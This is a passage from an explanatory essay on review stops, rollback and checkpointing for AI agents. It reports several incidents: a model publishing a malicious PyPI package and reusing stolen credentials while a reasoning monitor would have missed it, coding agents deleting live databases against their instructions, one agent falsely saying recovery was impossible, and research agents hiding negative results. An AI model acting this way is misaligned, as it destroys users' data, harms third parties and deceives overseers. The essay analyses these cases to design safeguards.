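In one of the incidents that Anthropic found, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Its task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the company's files, it found instructions for new developers to install a package that didn't exist on PyPI. It published the malicious package under that name so that the company's systems would install it.

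The model needed an email address to register with PyPI. It tried to get a phone number so that it could open an email account, but couldn't find the money for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. By then, 15 real systems had installed and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get into that company's database.

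Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it didn't recognise some genuine security certificates. In July, Anthropic accepted that the model had believed this. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* said Anthropic should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said. Anthropic's researchers had restarted the run at several points, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

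A reviewer who stopped the upload could have found the problem by testing whether the machine could reach the real PyPI. Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped. When Anthropic later tested an AI monitor that reads such reasoning, the monitor treated the environment as simulated and would have missed the incident. The company's new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

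### The agent's own notes

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a run grows too long, the software around the model often replaces the earlier steps with a summary, and the agent continues from that. A person may still be able to read the full record, but the agent no longer has the details the summary left out. In the customer database example, "converted the consent field" would be a true summary that omits the blanks.

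Just before the compression, a reviewer or a second model could compare the summary with the original request and the agent's list of unconfirmed assumptions. The software could also keep the request word for word. These steps wouldn't solve the whole problem, because agents also break rules that are still in their context.

### How an agent deleted a company's live database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor had been doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Its login details didn't match, and it tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

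The agent searched for a credential that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that credential to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The command also deleted the backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

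The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to Abdelwahab, and PocketOS got all its data back, but nobody could count on that when the deletion happened. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. In a support thread about another volume, titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told a customer that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent.

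When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume. An agent's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but a reviewer would have needed to check these facts. The reviewer could have looked up which services used the volume and tried restoring a backup from somewhere else.

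But a list of stops drawn from the agent's plan would have left out that review, because the job didn't call for any deletion. The agent's written instructions forbade destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it sent one anyway. A stop would have worked here only if Railway's system, or software between it and the agent, had held every delete command for approval.

An agent may also be wrong about whether anyone can undo its mistake. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from investor Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent told Lemkin a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. An agent can presumably also make the opposite mistake and call a permanent step reversible, so a reviewer should test the recovery instead of relying on the agent's answer.

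### Other closing steps in infrastructure

Changing a database's structure can destroy information without deleting any records. Adding a column loses nothing, but merging two columns, shortening a text field or replacing three possible values with two can discard differences that nobody can reconstruct from the result. Before the switch to the new structure, a reviewer can convert a copy and compare its totals with the original's. In the customer database example, the number of blank consents would fall from 200,000 to zero, revealing the error without anyone reading individual records.

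Companies regularly replace, or "rotate", the secret keys that their programs use. If a key only controls access, cancelling the old one too soon locks out any program that still depends on it, but issuing that program a new key fixes the problem. If an agent destroys an old encryption key that some files still need, nobody can read those files again, even though they are still on the disk. The backups may need the same key. Before the agent destroys the old key, a reviewer should check which programs used it recently and try to open an old backup without it.

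Messages and payments take effect outside the company, so correcting a mistake depends partly on someone else. The company can apologise for an email, and a bank may help to recover a transfer. Checking them beforehand is usually simple. A reviewer can compare the number of recipients with the number expected, open a few of the messages, and match the payee and amount to an invoice.

An action's form doesn't always show whether it is a closing step. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* notes that a mouse click is a low-level action but is high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. A program that checks only for dangerous-looking commands would miss an agent clicking "Send" on a web page.

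### Research

In research, an agent can make an error permanent without deleting a file. Suppose an agent analyses data from a sleeping-pill trial with 40 volunteers and finds no clear effect. It then removes two people with odd readings and gets a significant result. The readings may be faulty, but the agent might never have looked for odd readings if the first analysis had shown an effect. The two records are still on file, yet nobody can now decide whether to exclude them without knowing which result that decision favours. A reviewer should therefore approve the rule for excluding data before the agent sees any outcomes.

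Using a test set can spoil it in the same way. Researchers set its examples aside to estimate how well a finished model will do on new cases. Suppose an agent builds 20 models, each of which is right 80 percent of the time, and tests them all on the same 500 examples. Chance moves each score by about 1.8 percentage points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)). If the models' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 83 percent on average, though it is no better than the others. Correcting the estimate requires new test data, which may be expensive or unavailable.

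*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that guards against this. For tasks with hidden data, the agents see only a public score, and a separate score on data that no agent sees decides the result. Where an agent writes the scoring program itself, the system first runs the program on cases with known answers, and then a second agent tries to make the program accept invalid solutions. This inspection happens before the search starts, while the score is still easy to change. In one run, however, the score pointed the wrong way and still passed every check.

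Choosing which results to report hides the others from the reader. If an agent tests 20 treatments that do nothing, and accepts a 5 percent risk of a false positive each time, it has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one false positive. A paper about only that treatment can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead, because a reader who knew about the other 19 tests would discount the result.

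### Registered reports

Some scientific journals use a form of staged inspection against these problems. In a registered report, the researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data, so reviewers can still ask for a larger sample or a better comparison. If the plan passes, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the study, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. The researchers may add analyses they thought of later, but they must label them.

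In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. The early review may not have caused all of this difference. Researchers may choose registered reports for ideas they doubt, and many of the reports repeated earlier studies. Even among those that tested something new, only about half had positive results.

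An agent's research plan would need a stricter form of advance review than a person's. When people plan an experiment, the results usually don't exist yet, but an agent often works with existing data and can run an analysis in seconds. A company would have to withhold the outcome data from the agent until a reviewer had approved the plan. Even that might not be enough with famous public datasets, because the model may have learned the results in training.

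### Where research agents fail

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of AI model and agent software, including Claude Opus 4.8. Each task came from a published study. The agent received the background and the unresolved question, and then worked alone from the first idea to a report and a review of that report. An AI judge read the reports, code, data and logs of all 800 runs and looked for 45 kinds of failure. These were common ones at each stage:

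| Stage | Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Replaced the measure that the task required with an easier one | 68.1% |
| Searching the literature | Searched too narrowly | 54.9% |
| Running experiments | Wrote code that didn't match the method it described | 72.1% |
| Analysis | Drew a conclusion that the method didn't support | 77.5% |
| Writing | Overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
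| Reviewing its own report | Found a critical flaw but left the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |

The stages show where a failure appeared, which may be later than where it began. An agent that chooses the wrong measure while planning can later draw an unsupported conclusion from it. The judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues have less confidence in the group of labels that includes the 82.5 percent figure.

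For most of these failures, the evidence was in the agent's own files. Its report described one method, and the code in the same folder used another. Releasing the report hides the mismatch from anyone who reads only the report. Just before release, a reviewer could trace each main claim to the code and output behind it. Fei and colleagues suggest that software could also block a report if the agent judged the result uninterpretable in its own review, until the agent changes either the result or the claim. They didn't test this.

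Some missed opportunities leave no contradiction for a reviewer to find. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 each to spend on the model. The papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach in the remaining five and a half days. They had dismissed promising ideas after testing them on small datasets that they picked or made up themselves.

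Nothing prevented the agents from returning to those ideas, so this was closer to lock-in than to a true closing step. Stopping for review at that point would still have been useful, because a reviewer could have asked whether the test was large enough to detect the effect if it existed. Later criticism did little good. None of the dozens of AI reviews recommended accepting the papers, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

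### Training on unchecked data

When a company trains a model on faulty examples, their influence spreads across billions of numbers inside it. The company still has the examples, but it can't find and delete the numbers that came from any one of them. The dependable fix is to return to an earlier copy of the model and train again without the bad data, which can be very expensive.

It can also be hard to work out which data caused a problem. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic studied its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series to learn why Mythos 5 had dismissed evidence that the internet was real, but found no single root cause.

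Before training starts, a reviewer can check where the training examples came from and read a random sample. If 1 percent of the examples were faulty, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing none of them. A clean sample is good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, if the reviewer would recognise a faulty example. But it is weak protection against rare faults, because a million examples could still include almost 10,000 faulty ones at a rate just below 1 percent.

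### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A new AI model can write the code, filter the data and run the experiments for the next one. An unnoticed flaw in the new model may pass through this work into its successor, and people may then have to search both models for the cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the law should set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human involvement.

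Anthropic has adopted a small version of this. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if AI escaped human control after six more generations of models, the waits would have delayed this by only 84 days.

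That criticism treats the wait as a way to slow progress, but the wait could also give people time to inspect the model before others build on its work. Its value for inspection depends on what they do in that time. The commitment sets a length of time but, unlike a hold point, no test that the model must pass before the wait ends. Anthropic's own incidents suggest that two weeks could be enough for some problems and useless for others. Its staff found three break-ins within a day of starting to look, but the fourth went unnoticed for about seven months, and the company's checks before release hadn't shown how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

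### A catalogue of closing steps

| Step | What is lost | Hidden or irreversible? | What to check just before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Code** | | | |
| Releasing an interface | The freedom to change it without breaking other programs | Irreversible, more so with each user | Whether a newcomer can use it correctly |
| Merging a very large change | A realistic chance that someone reads it | Hidden, then hard to reverse as others build on it | How the pieces fit, after a review of each one |
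| Publishing a package | Control over the copies | Irreversible | The contents, the destination and who authorised it |
| Compressing the agent's notes | Details that the summary omits | Hidden from the agent | The summary against the request and open assumptions |
| **Infrastructure** | | | |
| Deleting data or backups | The originals and anything to compare with them | Both | What else uses the data, and whether a separate backup restores |
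| Changing a database's structure | Differences that the new layout can't hold | Both | Totals and sample records in a converted copy |
| Destroying an old key | Access to anything that still needs it | Irreversible if it encrypts data | Recent uses of the key, and whether old backups open without it |
| Sending messages or money | Control over what the recipient does | Irreversible | Recipients, contents and amounts |
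| **Research** | | | |
| Excluding data after seeing results | A decision made without knowing the answer | Both | The exclusion rule, before the agent sees outcomes |
| Using the test set to choose a model | An unbiased estimate of performance | Irreversible without new data | Whether the choice of model is final |
| Reporting selected results | The reader's view of the other tests | Hidden | The full list of analyses, and the files behind each claim |
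| Training on unchecked data | The ability to remove one example's influence | Both | The data's origin and a random sample |
| Using a new model to build its successor | The chance to find its flaws before other work depends on them | Both, increasingly | The new model's behaviour, against criteria set in advance |

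## When is it better to keep work undoable than to stop for inspection?

A company can sometimes remove the step that makes work irreversible instead of inspecting the work before that step. For example, if an agent can't permanently delete old customer records, nobody has to approve its deletions in advance.

### Access panels and photographs

Builders sometimes do this with an access panel. A plumber who fits a small door behind a bath can examine or repair the valve years later without breaking any tiles. But a house can't have a panel at every joint, so someone has to guess where the trouble will be.

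Photographs are a cheaper way to record work before it is hidden. The UK government's *Approved Document L* (2026), its guidance on home energy rules in England, calls for one photograph of each listed detail before builders cover it. The details include the insulation at the edge of the ground floor and under the eaves. Each photograph should record its location, date and time, and anyone may take it.

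An energy assessor then reviews the photographs, according to *Photographic Evidence in Appendix B of Approved Document L Volume 1* (2023), guidance from the British new-home warranty provider NHBC. If one shows that the builder changed a detail, the assessor recalculates the home's energy performance. The building inspectors and the owner also receive the photographs.

Photographs let someone examine the insulation after the wall is closed, without holding up the builders. They don't make repairs any cheaper, and they can reveal missing insulation but probably not a slow leak. NHBC also warns that builders sometimes fail to take a photograph, although the guidance assumes they always do.

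### How software keeps work undoable

Software offers more ways to keep a step undoable. In the customer database example, the agent could first work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions can't affect the real system. It would convert a copy of the records while the website kept using the originals. If the result was wrong, the company could delete the copy.

The company could also take a snapshot, a saved copy of the system's current state, and roll back to it if necessary. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that copying a project's folder takes between 0.1 and 10 seconds, and presents a method that saves and restores an agent's whole sandbox in milliseconds. At that speed, a system could take a snapshot every few steps. The method covers running programs as well as files, because restoring only the files can leave them inconsistent with the programs using them.

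Delayed deletion hides data at once and destroys it later. *Data Integrity*, a chapter from Google's book on running reliable systems, gives 15, 30, 45 and 60 days as common delays. In Google's experience, people report or detect most hijacked accounts and data problems within 60 days. In the PocketOS incident, the agent's command made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway has since delayed the deletion of backups as well as volumes.

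A preview shows changes before any of them takes effect. Railway's website collects a user's changes, such as adding a service or removing a database, and applies them only when the user confirms. The user can discard some and keep the rest. A preview helps only if it is short enough to read, so if a change converts two million records, the preview should show totals instead of listing each one.

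Finally, a company can release a change to a few users first. If it moved 1 percent of its customers to the new database, about 2,000 people would have a false consent on record instead of 200,000. The company would still have to check that group for problems before moving everyone else.

### Holding a whole task until it is confirmed

Databases have long grouped changes into transactions, which either take effect completely or leave no lasting change. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. The task's effects become final only if the task meets its conditions. Otherwise, the software reverses or offsets them.

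*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's work undoable until the end of the task. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow copy, which the agent sees, and leaves the real file as it was. It holds the agent's outgoing messages in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end, Cordon checks the task as a whole, then either applies the changes and releases the messages or discards them all.

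Reviewing several actions together can reveal problems that no single action shows. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a message to its team. Each action is reasonable, but together they could leak the key.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 of these actions before they happened, detected 5 afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 beforehand. In separate tests, its median rollback took about 4 milliseconds. The researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score doesn't show how it would handle an unexpected mistake.

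*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats actions differently depending on how easily software can undo them. When an agent books a holiday, the system reserves the hotel immediately, because it can cancel the reservation later, perhaps for a fee. It delays the confirmation email until the whole booking succeeds.

They ran 500 trials in which the task failed or was cancelled, so the email should never have gone out:

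| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reverse the agent's actions afterwards | 400 |
| Return the agent to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email labelled as the wrong kind of action | 300 |

Atomix also released all 500 emails in trials where sending was correct. Two older methods matched its result but needed 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row of the table shows how much depends on the person who labels the tools.

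Neither system would necessarily catch the false consents. Cordon can block a mass deletion because someone has set a limit on deletions, but changing a blank to a "yes" breaks no such limit. Mohammadi and colleagues leave checking the meaning of the work to a separate step, which a company can add just before the effects become final. A hold point would fit naturally there, since the reviewer could see all the work before any of it took effect.

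### Keep the old database, or inspect before deleting it?

The company could delete the old customer records after an inspection, or skip the inspection and keep them for 30 days. Keeping the old database would cost $50 if it takes up 500 gigabytes and storage costs $0.10 per gigabyte a month. The inspection would cost $160 if a reviewer paid $80 an hour needs two hours to compare a sample of records, and the agent might have to wait for the reviewer.

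The cheaper option may leave more risk. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that someone notices the false consents within 30 days, perhaps because a customer complains about a marketing email. Suppose also that a reviewer would find the error 70 percent of the time. The company could also do both, by keeping the records and having the reviewer compare them at some point during the 30 days. If the two chances are independent, the options compare like this:

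| | Keep for 30 days | Inspect, then delete | Keep for 30 days and inspect in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 | $160, plus any waiting | $210, with no waiting |
| Chance that the originals are gone before anyone finds the error | 60% | 30% | 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% |

These figures are only illustrative, and a different error could reverse the ranking. If the agent had lost every customer's address, someone would almost certainly notice within days, and keeping the old copy would be cheaper and safer than a single inspection.

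Doing both also gives the reviewer a month to compare the records while the agent keeps working. But the company might send a marketing email on the second day, and restoring the records wouldn't unsend it. The company should therefore hold back marketing until the reviewer has finished, but the rest of the website can go live.

A longer delay before data is permanently deleted would give people more time to notice a mistake, but the company would also keep personal data it no longer needs, including records that some customers may have asked it to delete. Google notes that long delays are impractical for systems that must guarantee that data is destroyed promptly.

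### Where undo fails

A rollback cannot recall a sent message, leaked data or a payment. Software can only compensate afterwards, for example by refunding the payment. *AtomicFaaS* (2026) points out that other systems can see the original effect until the compensation runs, and that even successful compensation produces an equivalent state, not the original one. For example, a customer who is refunded after a week has still gone without the money for that week.

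Undo may also have limits that the agent doesn't know about. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that online services include in each response whether the caller can undo the action and for how long. For example, a customer might be able to cancel a computer rented from a cloud service but not get a refund.

An undo usually has to be prepared before the action, because no command can restore a deleted database if the only copy is gone. In *CoAgent* (2026), each tool therefore saves whatever its undo will need before it acts, such as a copy of the database it is about to delete. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared restoring a saved copy with writing an undo afterwards. The researchers changed an agent's instructions, hid the old version, and had an AI model write instructions to reverse the change. Three attempts produced agents whose behaviour agreed with the original's at 0.75, 0.83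 and 0.90, while separate runs of the original agreed with each other at 0.95 or higher. Restoring the saved instructions brought back the original behaviour.

The saved copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks on agents and found that only protected backups survived when the attack also destroyed the agent's own backups.

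Returning an agent to a checkpoint can cause new harm, because it erases the agent's memory of its later actions without undoing their effects on the outside world. *ACRFence* (2026) restored an agent to a point just before an irreversible action, and the agent repeated the action in all 10 trials.

A lost message can cause the same problem without any rollback. Suppose an agent charges a customer $1,200 and the payment succeeds, but the confirmation never arrives. If the agent simply tries again, it will charge the customer twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small open-weight models, which completed 84 percent of the tasks under normal conditions. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47 percent of the cases they could otherwise handle. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53 percent of trials. Commercial models showed a similar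 gap between normal work and recovery.

One fix is to attach a unique label to each request so that the service can detect and ignore repeats. This eliminated duplicates in the three tasks where the service supported such labels, but made little difference where the service ignored them.

A rollback also discards good work done after the snapshot, such as new orders, so the company would do better to repair only the consent field. But some customers whose consent was blank may have since chosen "yes" on the website, and the company can tell those answers from the false ones only if it logged changes. Google warns that merging restored data with current data makes recovery much more complicated. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that refuses to undo a record if another valid record still depends on it, which prevents contradictions but can leave a person to sort out the linked records.

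A company also can't assume that its backups work. Google recommends restoring data regularly as a test, because a backup may be empty or take too long to load. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that researchers often test recovery only in settings they can reset, so the results may not carry over to live services.

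Undo helps only if someone notices the error in time. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved gradual damage discovered weeks or months after the faulty software went live. By then, a copy kept for only 30 days might have expired. Hidden errors therefore still require inspection, even when the work can be undone.

Programs can do some of that checking. Gmail's developers run programs every day to search for inconsistencies in stored data, and expect to detect such bugs within 24 hours. A daily comparison of the old and new consent totals would catch the error in the customer database, but only if someone thought to set it up.

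### A rule for choosing

The company should first make a step reversible if it can do so cheaply. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the system running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help. By that test, deleting PocketOS's database was irreversible, even though Railway later recovered it. The company should also test the undo and keep it available for longer than errors normally take to appear.

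If a step will hide work, the company should keep what a reviewer would need to check it, much as English builders keep photographs of insulation. For the customer database, that means the old records, the conversion script and a log of later changes. Someone also needs a deadline for examining them while the change can still be undone.

Many steps in code and infrastructure would no longer need a stop for inspection if companies made them undoable. For example, a company can delay a deletion, or disable an old encryption key for a month before destroying it. Steps that can't easily be made undoable, such as emailing every customer, making a large payment or publishing a software package, would still need a check beforehand.

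The choice is less clear in research. If an agent sees a trial's results too early, the company can restart it from a point before it saw them, which nobody can do with a human scientist. The restarted agent could then choose which data to exclude without knowing how that would affect the result. This works only if nobody tells the restarted agent the results and the company doesn't keep restarting it to get a preferred answer. Stopping the agent before it sees the results would avoid both problems.

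## Where should stops fall, and how many are worth their cost?

If a company can't cheaply make a step reversible, it can stop the agent for review before that step. The stop is worthwhile only if it prevents more loss, on average, than the review and any false alarms cause.

### When does one stop pay for itself?

Suppose a company measures every cost in hours of work and makes these estimates for one stop:

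| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that an error is present | 0.05 |
| d | Detection rate | 0.6 |
| L | Expected cost if the error passes | 200 hours |
| E | Cost of fixing the error at the stop | 2 hours |
| c | Cost of the check | 0.5 hours |
| a | Chance that the reviewer objects to sound work | 0.1 |
| F | Cost of a false alarm | 1 hour |

Without the stop, the company loses p·L, or 10 hours, on an average job. With the stop, it always pays c. If there is an error, it pays E when the reviewer finds it and L when the reviewer doesn't. If the work is sound, it pays F whenever the reviewer raises a false alarm. The expected cost is therefore:

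c + p·[d·E + (1 − d)·L] + (1 − p)·a·F = 0.5 + 4.06 + 0.095 ≈ 4.66 hours

The stop saves more than five hours per job. Comparing the two costs and cancelling what they share gives a general condition. A stop pays when:

p·d·(L − E) > c + (1 − p)·a·F

In the example, the left side is 0.05 × 0.6 × 198 = 5.94 hours and the right side is 0.595. If a missed error caused a loss of only 6 hours, the left side would be 0.12, and the stop would waste almost half an hour per job. With the other figures unchanged, the stop starts to save time overall when L exceeds about 22 hours. Deleting the only copy of two million customer records might be above that threshold, while merging a small change that one command can reverse is below it.

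The company doesn't need precise estimates when a missed error would add a lot of work. If a missed error would add 200 hours, the stop would save time overall even if the reviewer found only 7 percent of errors, or if only 1 job in 150 contained one. If it would add only 6 hours, about a quarter of jobs would have to contain an error for the stop to save time.

L is an average, so it has to include rare disasters. Suppose 98 of every 100 missed errors take 6 hours each to repair and the other two take 10,000 hours each. The average is about 206 hours. A company that set L to the typical 6 hours would skip a stop that it needed.

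A second check of the same work has fewer errors to find. If the first reviewer catches 60 percent of errors, the chance that the work still contains an error falls from 5 percent to 2 percent. A second reviewer who costs the same is worth the money only if they find more than 15 percent of the errors the first one missed. Someone with different expertise might find that many, but the same person looking again might not.

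### When a correction does more harm than the error

An hour may be far too low a value for F if an interruption throws the agent off course. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small AI model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60 percent, their system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning.

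The predictions were good, with an AUROC of 0.94. But on a set of questions that require several facts to answer, undoing actions cut the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64 to 38 percent. Another agent, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70 percent.

Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with two rates. The recovery rate, r, is the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues. The disruption rate, here called s, is the share of successful runs that it ruins. If p is the share of runs that would fail without any intervention, intervening raises the success rate only when:

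p·r > (1 − p)·s, or equivalently p > s/(r + s)

If we count tasks instead of hours and leave out the check itself, a stop breaks even when it rescues as many tasks as it ruins. In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, interventions rescued about 12 percent of an agent's failures and ruined about 56 percent of its successes. At those rates, intervening helps only if the agent would fail more than 82 percent of the time without it. The agent failed 89 percent of the time without help, so intervening should have helped. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding warnings raised the success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

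With these interventions, the agent learned that it was probably failing, but not why. A reviewer who points to the blank consent fields gives the agent something specific to fix, and may disrupt it less. A company can test this in a similar pilot by running about 50 jobs with and without the stop and counting how many succeed only with it and how many fail only with it.

### How far apart should regular checks be?

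Some long jobs have no obvious place to stop, so the company has to choose an interval. Engineers faced a similar choice with long computations, which save their state periodically so that they don't have to start again after a failure. The interval has to balance the time spent saving against the amount of work that a failure would force the computation to repeat.

Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, calculated how often to save work when people notice failures at once, as they do with a crash. Let C be the hours needed to save, W the hours of work between saves, and λ the number of failures per hour. Saving adds C/W hours to each hour of work. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average and destroys about W/2 hours of work, so crashes add about λW/2 hours to each hour of work. The total added time is smallest when W = √(2C/λ). For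 an IBM computer that failed about every 14.7 hours of running time and took 15 seconds to save, the best interval was 21 minutes.

J. T. Daly later refined the formula to include the restart time, R. According to *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015), a summary of Daly's paper, the interval becomes √(2C(M + R)), where M is the average time between failures. The difference is small if restarts are quick.

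An agent's mistakes are often like silent errors, which corrupt a computation without stopping it. The company therefore has to verify the work before saving it, or it may save the error too. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues derive the best interval for this case in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications* (2017).

Let V be the time needed to verify. Each interval now ends with a check and a save, which adds (V + C)/W hours to each hour of work. The chance of an error in one interval is about λW, if that number is small. Nobody notices the error until the check, so the computer has to redo all W hours, even if the error came in the last minute. This adds λW × W hours per interval, or λW per hour of work. The total overhead is approximately:

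(V + C)/W + λW

As W grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Setting the derivative, −(V + C)/W² + λ, to zero gives the best interval:

W = √((V + C)/λ)

At this point the two terms are equal, so the company spends as much time on checking and saving as on redoing work.

Suppose a check and a save take 15 minutes together, and the agent makes one serious error per 25 hours of work. Then W = √(0.25 × 25) = 2.5 hours. The table compares this with other intervals:

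| Hours between checks | Added by checking and saving | Added by redoing work | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| 10 | 2.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

The last total is too low, because the approximation ignores errors in the redone work. The true figure is more than 50 percent.

The company could estimate the error rate from past jobs. If an agent gets half of its 17-hour jobs right, and its errors come at a steady rate, it makes about one error every 25 hours. The estimate can be rough. If the company thought errors were a quarter as common as they are, it would check every 5 hours instead of every 2.5, and its overhead would rise from 20 percent to 25.

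The square root also means that the number of checks changes more slowly than the error rate. If a new model makes a quarter as many errors, the company should check half as often.

### Testing the formula on an AI agent

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, tested a version of this formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations. At each step it multiplied a long number by another, added a third and kept the last 16 digits, so one wrong digit made every later result wrong. The model made a mistake in 4.9 percent of steps.

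A program checked the result every k steps, and if it was wrong, the model redid all k. For n steps, an error chance of ε per step, and a check that costs as much as c steps, the expected cost is:

(n/k) × (k + c)/(1 − ε)^k

The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 steps of work. The formula predicted that, of the spacings they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would take the least work, and the measurements agreed. When a check counted as 1 step, checking every 4 steps had a predicted total of 24.4 steps of work and a measured total of 24.2. The formula predicted about 34 for checking every step and about 38 for checking only at the end.

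The test used a perfect checker and a task whose steps were all alike, so it shows that the arithmetic works under good conditions. Even on this task, Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that the model's error rate varied sharply from one calculation to another.

Each check also took the same effort however much work it covered, which is unrealistic for a person reading an agent's work. If the effort grows in proportion to the work, the best policy is to check after every step, because the reviewer reads the same total amount however often they check, and catching errors earlier leaves less work to redo.

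Only the fixed part of each check is a reason to check less often. This part includes the time a reviewer needs to open the files and remember what the job is about. If only 3 of the 15 minutes in the earlier example are fixed, and the rest is reading time that grows with the work, the best interval is √(0.05 × 25), or about 1.1 hours instead of 2.5. A good summary of the job so far reduces the fixed time, so a company that gives its reviewers one can have them check more often.

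### Saving more often than checking

An agent's system can now save its state in milliseconds, while a reviewer may need many minutes to check the work, so it makes sense to save much more often than anyone checks. When a check finds an error, the reviewer can test the saved copies to find the latest good one, and the agent can resume from there instead of redoing everything since the previous check.

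The gain has limits, because testing each old copy also takes time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) modelled a supercomputer that needed 6 seconds to save and 100 seconds to verify. Checking once every three saves worked best, but only slightly better than checking once per save.

They also found that saving often is risky when only a few copies are kept. In another of their examples, a computer keeps its last three saved states and has an error about every 9 hours, which comes to light by itself after about 18 minutes on average. When saving takes 10 minutes, the most efficient interval between saves is about 100 minutes, and the chance over ten days of work that an error stays hidden until no good copy is left is about 1 in 2,600. When saving takes only 1 minute, the most efficient interval falls to less than 35 minutes,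 so the three copies cover a much shorter period and the risk rises to 1 in 2.

An agent that saves every few steps and keeps only its latest copies could lose its last good state within minutes. The company can prevent this by keeping the last copy that passed a check, however old it is.

Saving copies of an agent's work may also be less useful than the formulas imply, because an agent that restarts doesn't repeat its earlier steps exactly. Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, interrupted a coding agent and let it recover with and without a particular saved copy. The first copy in a task protected 156.5 seconds of work and saved 100 seconds. A second copy, made one step later, protected another 41.8 seconds of work but saved no time. The 12 tasks were short, and the first step took up most of the work, so later copies might be more valuable in a longer job.

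### Placing checks between unequal steps

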